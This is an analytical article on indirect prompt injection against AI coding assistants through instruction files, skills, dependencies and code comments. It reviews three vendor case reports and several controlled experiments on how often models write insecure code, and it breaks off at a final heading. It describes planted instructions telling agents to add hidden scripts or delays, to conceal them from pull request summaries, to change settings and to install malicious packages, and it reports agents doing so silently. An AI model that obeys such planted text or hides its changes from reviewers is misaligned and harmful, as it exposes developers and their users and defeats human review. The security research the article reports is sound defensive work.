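# Planted instructions that lead AI coding assistants to write flawed code

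## How a planted instruction can end up as a flaw in finished code

AI coding assistants write and edit software from descriptions in ordinary language. The simpler ones suggest the next few lines in an editor. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, also edit files, run commands and open pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they join the project. Both kinds use a large language model to produce the code. A harness, the product built around the model, controls what the model reads, which tools it has and which actions need a person's approval.

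A planted instruction is text that an attacker adds to material an assistant reads, to change what the assistant does. Security researchers call the general technique indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker never talks to the assistant and needs no access to the developer's account. Often the attacker wants the assistant to leak a file or take some other unauthorised action immediately. But a planted instruction can also lead a coding assistant to answer an ordinary request with code that contains a security flaw, which can stay in the project for years.

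### What the assistant reads before it writes

The model receives other text along with the developer's request, which may be the shortest input. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) list open files, imported modules, pasted snippets, retrieved examples and code comments among the usual inputs, and note that much of this text comes from people the developer has never met. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) add bug reports, project and web documentation, and the manifests that list a project's packages.

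Instruction files tell an assistant how to work in a particular project, including how to run the tests, which naming style to use and where files are kept. According to the AGENTS.md project site, over 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, a plain Markdown format with no required fields. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* (2026) explains that Claude Code loads its own version, CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session, so the developer doesn't have to mention it. Cursor, an AI code editor, keeps project rules under version control with the code, and according to Cursor's *Rules*, it places the rules it applies at the start of the model's context. Anyone who can get a change to one of these files accepted can therefore add text to the assistant's context for everyone who works on the project.

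A planted paragraph may go unnoticed in an instruction file. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories and found that they grow through frequent small additions, so a new paragraph is routine. The median CLAUDE.md was 485 words long, and the median readability score for these files fell in the "difficult" band of a standard scale. Only 14.8% of all the files gave any instructions about security, so in most projects the file has no security rule that a planted paragraph would visibly contradict.

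A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a coding agent loads for certain tasks. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes the loading in stages. At startup, the agent sees only each skill's name and description. If the model judges a skill relevant to the task, it reads the full instructions and can then open other files in the package or run the scripts. The Agent Skills standard lets one skill work across different agents, so a malicious skill can affect more than one company's product. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others.

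### Why the model cannot tell who wrote what

All of this reaches the model as one sequence of text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes bugs. Its standing prompt *p* is to inspect a bug report and fix the problems, and the report *d* comes from an outsider. The system joins the two end to end and runs the model on the result, F(*p* ‖ *d*). Joining them this way does not prevent *d* from containing instructions of its own.

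Harnesses label the parts of a prompt. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the prompt as a list of items, each with a role. OpenAI ranks the roles by how much weight their content should carry: system, developer, user, assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that the input also includes AGENTS.md and information about the local environment.

But a role label records how text arrived, and text from a developer and a stranger can arrive the same way. Claude Code passes CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message, after the system prompt. Anthropic describes the content as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model may not follow it. Still, text that an outside contributor wrote into the file has the same role as the request the developer typed. Because the file is meant to contain instructions, a planted instruction doesn't have to get the model to treat data as instructions.

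The label helps less than one would hope even for text in other places, such as a web page or the output of a tool, where it ought to help more. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a classifier on a model's internal activations while the model read identical passages under different role labels, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then labelled passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as user text. Style outweighed the label, and the classifier still put an average probability of 85% on "the model's reasoning" and 2% on "user". In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. It is a reasonable guess that the same relation holds for flawed code, but those attempts tested only data theft.

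Other papers reach similar conclusions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful, but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, qualified by "if attainable". *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them.

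Even if that proof is right, it is only about perfection and doesn't tell us how often models follow planted instructions. In one agent test by Ye and colleagues, simple planted commands worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model except one, where they worked in 26%. More elaborate attacks worked far more often. Without the missing boundary, nobody can rule out compliance, and its frequency has to be measured by experiment.

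### From planted text to merged code in five steps

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a page where customers can download their invoices. Some weeks earlier, a maintainer merged a few lines that an outside contributor had written for the project's instruction file. The lines steer the agent away from writing permission checks.

The planted text first has to reach the model's context. This is almost certain if the text is in a file that loads every session. A comment deep in the source code reaches the model only if the harness opens that file, and a skill only if its description fits the task. Some products add a check at this stage. Claude Code asks for approval when a project's instruction file imports files from outside the working directory because, Anthropic explains, other people can commit files to a shared project. The approval dialog doesn't cover text in the instruction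 file itself, which needs no import.

Next, the model either follows the planted instruction or doesn't. The compliance rate is the share of trials in which it does.

If the assistant complies, it may disclose this to the user in its reply, the commit message or the pull request text. A sentence such as "I left out the ownership check, following the project rules" would probably end the attack. But the assistant may also say nothing. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, demonstrated a case in which the assistant added a script and never mentioned it in its reply.

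A colleague, the developer who made the request, or an automated tool then reviews the change. The miss rate is the share of flawed changes that a reviewer fails to flag. Finally, the merged code ships, unless a later test fails or someone rewrites the page before release.

The chance that a flaw goes all the way without a word from the assistant is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(flaw ships) = P(text reaches context) × P(model complies | reaches) × P(assistant stays silent | complies) × P(reviewer misses | silent) × P(code ships | missed)

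Each term after the first applies only to the cases that got through all the earlier steps. A flaw can also ship if the assistant does disclose and the reviewer approves the change anyway. The probability of that route adds to this one, but is probably much smaller. If every term were 0.8, the product would be about 0.33, and if every term were 0.5, it would be about 0.03. The rate of shipped flaws can therefore be low even when the compliance rate is high, provided that another step stops most of them.

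No study listed so far measures the whole chain, and a typical experiment covers one or two of its steps. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment on ten models starts with the planted text already in the context and does not test whether a developer would have let it in, accepted the code or deployed it. Multiplying a compliance rate from one study by a miss rate from another is valid only if both concern the same sort of flaw under similar conditions. For example, a model might readily follow a blunt instruction but produce a flaw that any reviewer would catch, so a miss rate from a study of subtle bugs would not apply to that code.

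Repetition, however, raises the attacker's chances, because an instruction file loads in every session and a single edit therefore gives the attacker many tries. If each session has a 2% chance of shipping a flaw, the chance of at least one shipped flaw in 50 sessions is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. This assumes that the sessions are independent, which isn't quite true because they share the same model and reviewers.

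### Four kinds of flaw, and how they look in review

The invoice page can go wrong in several ways. The agent might add an external script, so that every customer's browser loads code from an address the attacker controls, and the attacker can change that code long after the review. It might weaken the input validation. The page takes a file name from the customer, and a loose check lets someone request other files on the server. The agent might pick a dependency the attacker controls, such as a PDF generator, whose code then runs inside the application. Or it might omit a security check, such as the one confirming that an invoice belongs to the logged-in customer. The page still works in a demonstration, but anyone who changes the invoice number in the page's address can see someone else's bill.

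Karliner demonstrated only the external script. He names disabled input validation and bypassed authentication checks as further possibilities, without testing them.

Reviewers mostly work from a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes. An external script appears in the diff as a line with an unfamiliar address. An attacker's package also appears as a line, but the reviewer sees only its name because the dangerous code is elsewhere. Weak validation code is in the diff itself, but it is hard to spot because a bad check looks a lot like a good one.

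When new code is missing a check, no line in the diff shows the omission, so the reviewer has to know what should be there to notice it. The check may be correctly absent from this file, because many applications verify permissions in one central place, and the reviewer has to read code outside the diff to find out. If an existing check is deleted, the diff shows the removed line. Karliner advises reviewers to look for "unexpected additions" such as external references and unusual imports, which is sensible for catching added scripts and packages but doesn't help them find a missing check.

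### Poisoned training data and ordinary insecure code

Insecure code from an assistant can have causes other than planted instructions, and two of them are easy to mix up with this one.

An attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from. Munir and colleagues trace this work from Schuster and colleagues, who poisoned code-completion systems in 2021, to the later attacks TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker. The attacker needs a way into the training or fine-tuning data, and the attack changes the model's weights, so it can affect people who never opened the attacker's project. To plant an instruction, an attacker only has to put it in something the assistant will read. The instruction works for as long as it stays in the context, and a maintainer who finds it can delete the text, which can't be done with what a model has learned from poisoned data.

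Models also write insecure code with no attacker involved. Munir and colleagues report that Pearce and colleagues found weaknesses in roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios in 2022. Some of the flawed programs counted in an experiment with a planted instruction would therefore have been flawed anyway. To account for them, the experiment needs a benign baseline, which is the rate of flawed code from the same model when nobody has planted anything. Suppose 60 out of 100 invoice pages lack the ownership check when the planted text is present. If 5 lack it without the text, the instruction accounts for about 55 of the flawed pages, but if 45 lack it without the text, the instruction accounts for only about 15.

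The baseline has to come from comparable tasks, ideally the same task with only the planted text removed. Munir and colleagues found that the models they tested produced flagged code 1.7–5.1% of the time on ordinary Python exercises, compared with Pearce's 40%. The two studies used different models and detectors, but their tasks also differed, and Munir and colleagues acknowledge that most of their benign tasks offered little opportunity for a vulnerability.

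How strongly a flaw suggests a planted instruction depends on how often the model produces that flaw without one. A model will hardly ever link to one particular attacker's address by accident, so a single external script loaded from that address is strong evidence. Models often leave out security checks, so one missing check shows very little about the cause, and only a comparison over many trials can separate the attacker's influence from the model's usual errors.

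## Case reports from commercial coding assistants

Three companies have published reports of commercial coding assistants that followed planted instructions. Pillar Security and NVIDIA wrote the planted text themselves and tried it on Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Forever Security found a file on a customer's computer that somebody else had written, then tested what it did.

### Pillar Security: a simple web page with an extra script

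In a March 2025 report, Karliner and his colleagues at Pillar Security described a malicious rules file they had written for Cursor. It looked like harmless advice on writing HTML, but it also contained text that the model could read and people could not see. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the hidden text told the assistant to add an external script to every file. It presented the script as a security measure required by company policy and told the assistant not to mention the script to the user.

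The researchers then asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page. The agent added a script that loads code from a site the attacker controls, and did not mention the script in its reply. Pillar's written account describes the Cursor run step by step and shows the Copilot run in a video. SC Media reports that both assistants added the script without mentioning it.

The assistants followed two planted instructions, one to add the script and one not to mention it, so the demonstration doesn't show whether they would have disclosed the script without the second instruction. Karliner adds that the chat history and logs held no trace of the change. The added line was still visible in the finished file. Because the page was so short, a developer who opened the file would have had a fair chance of noticing the line, but probably a much smaller chance if the agent had written forty files.

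The written account doesn't name the models or say how many attempts were made, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. The assistants may have complied every time, or the researchers may have reworked the text until it succeeded.

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. On 6 March Cursor answered that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent a fuller demonstration the next day, and on 8 March Cursor repeated that this was not a vulnerability on its side. GitHub received the report on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting what Copilot suggests.

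The vendors have a point, since a rules file exists to change what the assistant writes and no product can determine which changes the project's owner wants. But their answer relies entirely on someone reviewing the finished code. A maintainer could have stopped the attack earlier by reading the rules file before merging it, except that the text was hidden. Karliner found that the hidden characters were also invisible in GitHub's pull request view, where a maintainer would normally look.

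By 1 May 2025, GitHub's website had begun to show a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text, a change that Karliner credits to Pillar's research. The warning helps people who view the file on the website, but it does not address planted instructions in visible text. A busy maintainer might also approve one of those if it appears in a long file. Karliner's record of the disclosure lists no change by Cursor.

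### NVIDIA: a five-minute delay missing from the summary

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which the planted text came from a dependency. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote a program in the Go language that prints "Hello, World!". The program used a malicious library that the team had also written. When Codex prepared the project for work, the build step ran the library, which wrote a new AGENTS.md file into the project.

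The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the start of every Go program and not to mention it in its summaries, commit messages or pull request text. The instructions also called for a code comment asking any AI tool that summarised the change not to mention the delay. The file included a claim that these instructions overrode the user's requests.

The developer in the test asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". Codex added the delay and the comment, but the pull request summary omitted the delay. The modified program that NVIDIA shows still has the old greeting, so Codex also seems to have dropped the requested change, as the planted text required.

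A developer who opened the diff would have found a pause that nobody had asked for, a comment in plain English asking AI tools to hide it, and no new greeting. NVIDIA writes that the delay "goes unnoticed", but the test had no human reviewer, and it was an automated summariser that missed the delay. The case is worrying mainly for teams that approve small changes based on the summary.

NVIDIA says the comment kept the delay out of the summary. That may be right, but the planted file also contained an instruction for the coding agent itself not to mention the delay, and the post describes no run that used only one of these instructions. If the comment did keep the delay out, the attack got past two automated readers in a row, and the second didn't need to see the planted file. Such a comment could also undermine NVIDIA's recommendation to have dedicated security agents audit pull requests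 written by AI, because those agents would read the same comments.

The attack is probably not limited to Go. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) argues that it can work in any language whose build tools run code while fetching or installing dependencies, and lists Python, Node.js, Ruby and Rust. The paper also notes that Codex merges several AGENTS.md files, from the user's home folder down to the folder it is working in. A file planted in a subfolder can therefore add to or override a project's legitimate instructions without changing the maintainers' own file.

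### Does the delay add anything to a compromised dependency?

NVIDIA sent its report to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. Later that month, OpenAI asked how much more risk the attack posed than an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether the change would be visible in the diff. NVIDIA answered that an AI-assisted attack can adapt to its target and that manual diff review has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that already posed by compromised dependencies and existing inference APIs, which let any program call a model. It planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment".

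OpenAI's answer is hard to dispute for the attack as NVIDIA built it. The greeting program calls the malicious library every time it runs, so the attacker could have put the five-minute delay in the library to get the same effect without an agent. A library that runs during the build can also read secrets from the environment or edit the source files directly.

The agent does help an attacker when the dependency they control never reaches the customer. Many dependencies are used only to build or test a program. An attacker who controls a testing tool can run code on a developer's machine but not in the finished product, and a flaw in the project's own source code would give them a way into the product. The tool could edit the source itself, but a fixed script has to work on code its author has never seen. An agent can read the project and fit the flaw to it. The change then arrives in a pull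 request that a colleague was expecting, with a summary that describes the original request.

OpenAI's mention of inference APIs presumably answers this point, because malware on an ordinary laptop could call its own model to write the flaw. In NVIDIA's test, however, the agent had no internet access. A library under the same restriction couldn't call an outside model while the agent was working, so the only model available to it would be the one inside Codex.

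Cleaning up would also be harder. Even if a team discovers a malicious library and removes it or goes back to an earlier version, code that an agent wrote into the project under the library's influence stays there until someone finds it, and a search for the library's name won't reveal it.

The bigger weakness in OpenAI's answer is that it depends on the attacker already having a compromised dependency, when the same text can reach Codex without one. In July 2026 the security vendor Backslash Security described an attack in which someone commits a malicious AGENTS.md to a shared repository, and a developer copies the repository and gives Codex a routine task. In its tests, the command-line version of Codex read the developer's cloud keys and login tokens for npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, before starting the task. The attacker began with only a text file and no ability to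 run code, so nearly all of the added risk came from Codex following the file's instructions. Backslash tested credential theft, not the writing of flawed code, but its result suggests that Codex would still act on hostile text in an instruction file a year after NVIDIA's disclosure.

OpenAI was right about the case it considered, but its reasoning doesn't apply to planted files that arrive through a pull request, a copied repository or a download.

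### Forever Security: a file on a customer's computer

On 22 October 2026 Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that a coding agent on a customer's computer had tried to install function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the file was aimed at Codex and looked like dull engineering guidelines. The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years, and npm has since removed it.

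Forever says its software stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran. The published accounts do not cover what the customer had asked the agent to do, or whether the agent said anything about the package. Those details are known only for the laboratory tests, and even that coverage has much more detail on what the agents did than on what they told the user.

In the tests, the researchers opened Codex in a folder with the planted file and gave it a task, which could be anything. Before starting it, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, in any project. Forever says the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute package that opens a calculator. The researchers ran the real package only once, inside an isolated virtual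 machine.

The file that worked on Codex did not work on Claude Code, which the researchers found much harder to fool. They wrote a separate CLAUDE.md that instead aimed to make Claude Code send its traffic to a server they controlled. About 50% of attempts succeeded. Each redirected request carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. In about a fifth of the tests, they also got the agent to run code within the same session.

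These figures can't be used to rank the two products because the tests used different files and defined success differently, as installing a program in one and redirecting traffic in the other. The Codex rate also comes from one particular document, and Help Net Security notes that Codex refuses a short, bare request to install a package. It gives the percentages without the number of attempts, so readers can't judge how reliable "more than 90%" is. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* adds that success depends on the agent's configuration and permissions.

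Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that Forever's post is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures. Cornelißen also notes that since September, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md files in folders without a CLAUDE.md. One planted file can therefore now reach both products, though the researchers' trouble with Claude Code suggests it wouldn't work equally well on both.

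### How the file got there

David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever could not determine how the file reached the customer's computer. The researchers did show one way it could have happened. A web page can start a download without a click, and common browsers save downloads to one folder without asking each time, so a page can put an AGENTS.md file in Downloads. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the news site BleepingComputer successfully tested this demonstration with a harmless file. Playtech notes that whether it works depends on the browser and its settings.

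Forever's post conflates the possible route with the actual case. Its subtitle states that attackers are dropping agent instructions into Downloads folders from the web. Its summary for managers describes a website placing the file and continues, "This isn't theoretical: we caught it on a real customer's machine." The company caught a planted file and an agent obeying it, but it did not catch a website delivering the file. The file might have come inside an archive or from other malware already on the machine. If it came from malware, the attacker would have had code running before the agent read anything, which is much closer to NVIDIA's scenario.

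Forever also measured how often people work in ways that could expose them to planted instructions. About half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could in principle download the file that later misleads it. These figures measure risky habits rather than attacks, and they come from companies that pay for agent monitoring, whose developers may not work like others.

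### "Nothing to patch"

Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. According to Clubic, both vendors advise users to start agents only in the project's own folder and to keep on both the approval prompts and the sandbox, which limits what an agent's commands can reach. Clubic quotes neither company, and Playtech attributes much the same advice to unnamed specialists, so it is unclear how far this was an official response.

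The vendors' replies are better documented for another Forever report, which described how flaws in coding tools' built-in web browsers let a malicious project read files elsewhere on the computer. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined it, citing the prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. Gal Weizman, one of the Forever researchers, told the site that agents are unusable in a folder the developer hasn't trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. OpenAI had not answered Forever by the end of October.

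Trust prompts work particularly badly for the Downloads folder because its contents change all the time. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. If the user chose to trust the folder in March, that decision also covers an AGENTS.md file that arrives in October.

"Nothing to patch" therefore seems too strong, and it serves the commercial interests of a company that sells monitoring. A harness could ask the user before it loads an instruction file that is new or has changed since the last session. Claude Code already asks about imports from outside the working directory. Users could easily click through such a prompt, as Weizman says of the existing one, but it would at least show them that the file is there.

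### One planted file in use, but no confirmed shipped flaw

The three reports show that widely used assistants have followed planted instructions in their instruction files, and that at least two of them left an unrequested change out of the text the user sees. If Forever's account is accurate, someone outside a research team has also written such a file for a coding agent, and the file reached a real computer.

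Other evidence of hostile files in circulation is less directly relevant. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file in a Cursor folder, packaged as a coding challenge, that causes hidden code to download and run when a developer opens the project. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security firm, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google links it to a known threat actor. The attack aims to run malware on the developer's machine rather than plant a subtle flaw in a project. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) relays a report that some open-source maintainers, annoyed by AI assistants, have planted destructive instructions in their own projects. The maintainers of a testing library called jqwik put theirs in the library's output. Hackaday says it is unclear whether any agent has obeyed such an instruction.

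We can't tell from these reports how often such attacks happen or succeed. A security company has far more reason to publish a demonstration that worked than the attempts that failed. Forever's percentages describe what an agent does once the file is in its folder, and one discovery among an unstated number of monitored computers is almost no evidence of how many developers will encounter such a file. Measuring compliance properly requires controlled tests with many trials and a stated number of attempts.

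Incident databases can make the problem look better documented than it is. The OECD's *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants*, an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, classifies Pillar's finding as an incident whose harm is "direct and realized". Software generated that assessment, and the entry names no victim. Pillar's report describes a demonstration by researchers, so anyone who estimates real attacks by counting the monitor's entries would wrongly include this one.

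None of these sources documents a confirmed case in which a planted instruction led an assistant to write a subtle flaw, such as a missing permission check, that then shipped in a product. The file on the customer's computer comes closest, and it went after the developer's machine with a known malicious package. (A quieter attack would get the assistant to recommend the attacker's package as its own choice, which researchers have tested in separate experiments.)

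This absence is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Forever noticed the customer's file because the agent tried to use a package already on a list of known malware, and no such list exists for permission checks that an agent left out. A developer who found one missing a year later would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake, especially if the planted text was no longer in the instruction file. On the other hand, attackers may have had little use for subtle flaws so far. They can use a stolen login token the same day, while a planted flaw is useful only if it survives review, ships and stays in place until they return.

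## Experiments on insecure code from planted comments

The case reports show that planted instructions can work on commercial assistants, but don't give rates that others could check. In October 2026, Munir and colleagues published a controlled experiment with 700 programs per model in each of two conditions. When a comment in the code contained an insecure instruction, all ten models wrote flawed code more than three-quarters of the time. Much of that result probably comes from a task that is easier than getting a model to leave out a check it would normally write.

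### The test programs and the detector

Each test program is a small, unfinished web application in Flask, a Python framework. Input from a visitor, such as a file name, reaches an operation that an attacker could abuse. Where the code is missing, a comment describes an insecure way to complete it. The 700 programs cover ten weakness classes. Four are forms of injection, in which a visitor's input runs as part of a database query (SQL), an XML query (XPath), a system command or the script of a web page. The other six are path traversal (which exposes files outside the intended folder), server-side request forgery (which makes the server contact an address the visitor chose), open redirects, unsafe deserialization, overly permissive cross-origin settings and leaks of sensitive information.

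For comparison, the same models completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless instructions. Both conditions used the same prompt to complete the parts marked by the comment and return only the finished code.

The models have 3 to 13 billion parameters and publicly available weights. Four are base models, which have only learned to continue text, and six are instruction-tuned, which means they were further trained to follow requests. Each model wrote one completion per program and always chose the most probable next token, so a rerun should produce the same code. The researchers counted every completion and classed a refusal as safe unless it came with flawed code.

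Five tools then examined every program. Bandit, a scanner for Python, looks for risky calls. A taint analyser follows visitor input through the code to sensitive operations. The others are a set of hand-written patterns, a search for exposed passwords and keys, and a small language model, Phi-3, that assesses what the code does. A program counts as vulnerable if any of the five reports a weakness of medium severity or above, even if it differs from the one in the comment.

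### The measures, worked for one model

The vulnerable-output rate (VR) is the share of a model's completions that count as vulnerable. Munir and colleagues compare the two conditions in two ways:

absolute shift = VR(planted comment) − VR(ordinary task)

ratio = VR(planted comment) / VR(ordinary task)

Granite-4.0-H-Micro, an instruction-tuned IBM model with 3 billion parameters, wrote 12 insecure programs out of 700 (1.7%) on ordinary tasks. With planted comments, it wrote 589 out of 700 (84.1%), which is about 49 times as many and an increase of 82.4 percentage points.

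| Model | Parameters | Type | Ordinary task | Planted comment | Shift (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | 7B | Base | 3.6% | 77.4% | 73.8 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-base | 6.7B | Base | 4.7% | 87.7% | 83.0 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-base | 7B | Base | 4.6% | 88.4% | 83.8 | 19.3 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro-Base | 3B | Base | 4.4% | 92.3% | 87.9 | 20.8 |
| StarCoder2-Instruct | 3B | Tuned | 5.1% | 88.6% | 83.5 | 17.2 |
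| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 6.7B | Tuned | 3.0% | 85.0% | 82.0 | 28.3 |
| Granite-3B-Code-Instruct | 3B | Tuned | 3.7% | 86.7% | 83.0 | 23.3 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 3B | Tuned | 1.7% | 84.1% | 82.4 | 49.1 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 13B | Tuned | 2.9% | 77.6% | 74.7 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7B | Tuned | 3.6% | 84.7% | 81.1 | 23.7 |

The shift is a better measure than the ratio, which depends heavily on a small number of flagged ordinary programs. StarCoder2-Instruct has a slightly larger shift than Granite-4.0-H-Micro but only about a third of the ratio, because the detector flagged 36 of StarCoder2-Instruct's ordinary programs and 12 of Granite's. Some of those flags may be false alarms. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran automated checkers on small Flask programs written by current coding agents, with and without a harmless rules file, then reviewed all 31 warnings by hand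 and found that all were false alarms.

### Ten models with similar rates

The rates ranged from 77.4% to 92.3% with planted comments, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks. Model size made no obvious difference. The largest model, CodeLlama-13B, had a rate near the bottom of the range, and one of the smallest had the highest.

Base models averaged 86.5% and instruction-tuned models 84.5%. A standard significance test can miss a real difference when there is too little data, so Munir and colleagues used an equivalence test. It checks whether the plausible range for the difference fits inside a margin set in advance, here 10 points either way. The 90% confidence interval ran from −5.5 to +9.5 points, so the groups narrowly passed. They would have failed with a margin of 5 points. With four models in one group and six in the other, the test rules out only a large difference.

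Three pairs of models allow a closer comparison because the base and tuned versions share the same original training. The tuned version had the lower rate each time, by 2.7 points for DeepSeek, 3.7 for Qwen and 8.1 for Granite 4.0. The interval for Granite is 5.3 to 11.0 points, so tuning probably helped there, but the tuned model's rate was still 84.1%. The base models already show the behaviour, which is good evidence that training a model to follow requests doesn't create it.

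Among the flawed programs from the planted condition, 86.2–91.0% had a weakness rated high or critical. Three of the five tools attach a fixed severity to each rule, so this range partly reflects which weaknesses the researchers chose to test. A high rating also doesn't prove that anyone could exploit the program once deployed.

The hand-written detection patterns might have matched the requested weaknesses too closely, so the researchers recalculated the rates without them. The main result held, with rates of about 62–79% for eight models and about 46–54% for StarCoderBase and CodeLlama-13B. For two models, the researchers also moved the comment to the top and bottom of the file, which changed the rates by no more than about seven percentage points. They used only 30 programs per position, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

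### What the comments asked for

In the experiment that produced the 84% rate, the prompt tells the model to complete whatever the comment marks, and the comment is the only description of the missing code. A model that ignored the comment would have nothing to write, so the rate doesn't measure how often an attacker's instructions override a developer's. In the invoice page example, by contrast, the developer describes the page and the planted text changes how the agent builds it. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a harmless request paired with a malicious instruction in a separate file.

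The insecure aim is also plain in the comments, some of which name the dangerous function to use. In the paper's example, the program takes the name of a command from a web request, and the comment is an instruction to write code that runs it. Code that does only this lets any visitor choose what runs on the server, whereas a careful programmer might allow only commands on an approved list. A developer who typed the same request in good faith would probably get the same code, so the experiment mostly measures whether a model follows an instruction without adding a safeguard nobody mentioned.

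The ordinary tasks used as a baseline gave the models few chances to go wrong, while every program in the planted condition handles visitor input in a risky place. The experiment didn't measure how often these models would write flawed Flask code if the comment were harmless. As an illustration, if that rate were the 40% that Pearce and colleagues found for Copilot, Granite's shift would fall from 82 points to 44, and its ratio from 49 to about 2.

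The researchers give two reasons for not running matched pairs. They had written the ordinary tasks separately, so no matching harmless versions existed. And when the risky pattern is in the surrounding program, the detector would flag the completion regardless of the comment. The second reason also makes the published rates less reliable, because the detector may have flagged some of the 589 flawed Granite programs for code the researchers supplied rather than for anything the model wrote. The paper doesn't report how many.

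None of the ten classes is a missing permission check, but path traversal, open redirects and server-side request forgery often come from weak validation. The result therefore suggests that small models won't reliably add validation when a comment describes a function that needs it. It doesn't show whether planted text could make a model drop a check it would otherwise have written. The tools would also have trouble measuring missing checks, because they mainly look for dangerous code that is present.

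The findings are also limited by the models tested, which are far smaller than those behind commercial assistants. The CodeLlama and StarCoder families date to 2023. The paper contains one example from a larger recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused a direct request to let visitor input set administrator attributes but wrote the code when the same aim appeared as a comment in a completion task. This single example is not included in the paper's measurements, but it suggests that a model's refusal in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do when completing code.

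### Comparisons on the same tasks

Two other experiments kept the task fixed and changed only the added text. The older one, reported in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024), compared completions with and without an inserted comment on tasks covering 16 weakness types in five programming languages. The comment raised the rate of insecure completions by around 50 percentage points, and in most cases the models still wrote working code about as well. The systems included GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, so the problem is not limited to small open models.

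Because the tasks were the same, this experiment gives much stronger evidence than the Flask experiment that the comment caused the insecure code. But the researchers had selected each comment for its effect, and they assumed an attacker whose malicious editor plug-in adds it to every request. Such an attacker would already have a great deal of access to the developer's machine. Copilot's underlying models have also changed since then.

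Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, studied chat assistants that remember what users tell them. They stored a preference for an insecure practice, such as a weak way of generating random numbers, and then asked for code in a new session. As a baseline, they used the same tasks without a stored preference. They ran 194 tasks in five languages, three times each, on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Grok 4.2.

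The vulnerability rate rose for every model in every language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. In Python it rose by 13.8 points for GPT-4o, 11.3 for Gemini, 4.7 for Grok and 2.7 for Qwen. These Python tasks were chosen for their security risks, and more than half of the programs were vulnerable even without a stored preference. The 1.7–5.1% baseline in the Flask experiment therefore seems even less suitable for judging security-sensitive code.

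In Chen and colleagues' study, the preference came from the user, not a simulated attacker, so a model that follows it is arguably doing its job. The study still shows that one stored sentence can change security decisions in commercial models. The effect ranged from a few percentage points to half of all programs, depending on the model and language. Like the Flask comments, though, the stored sentence names the insecure practice directly.

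### Vague requests with no attacker

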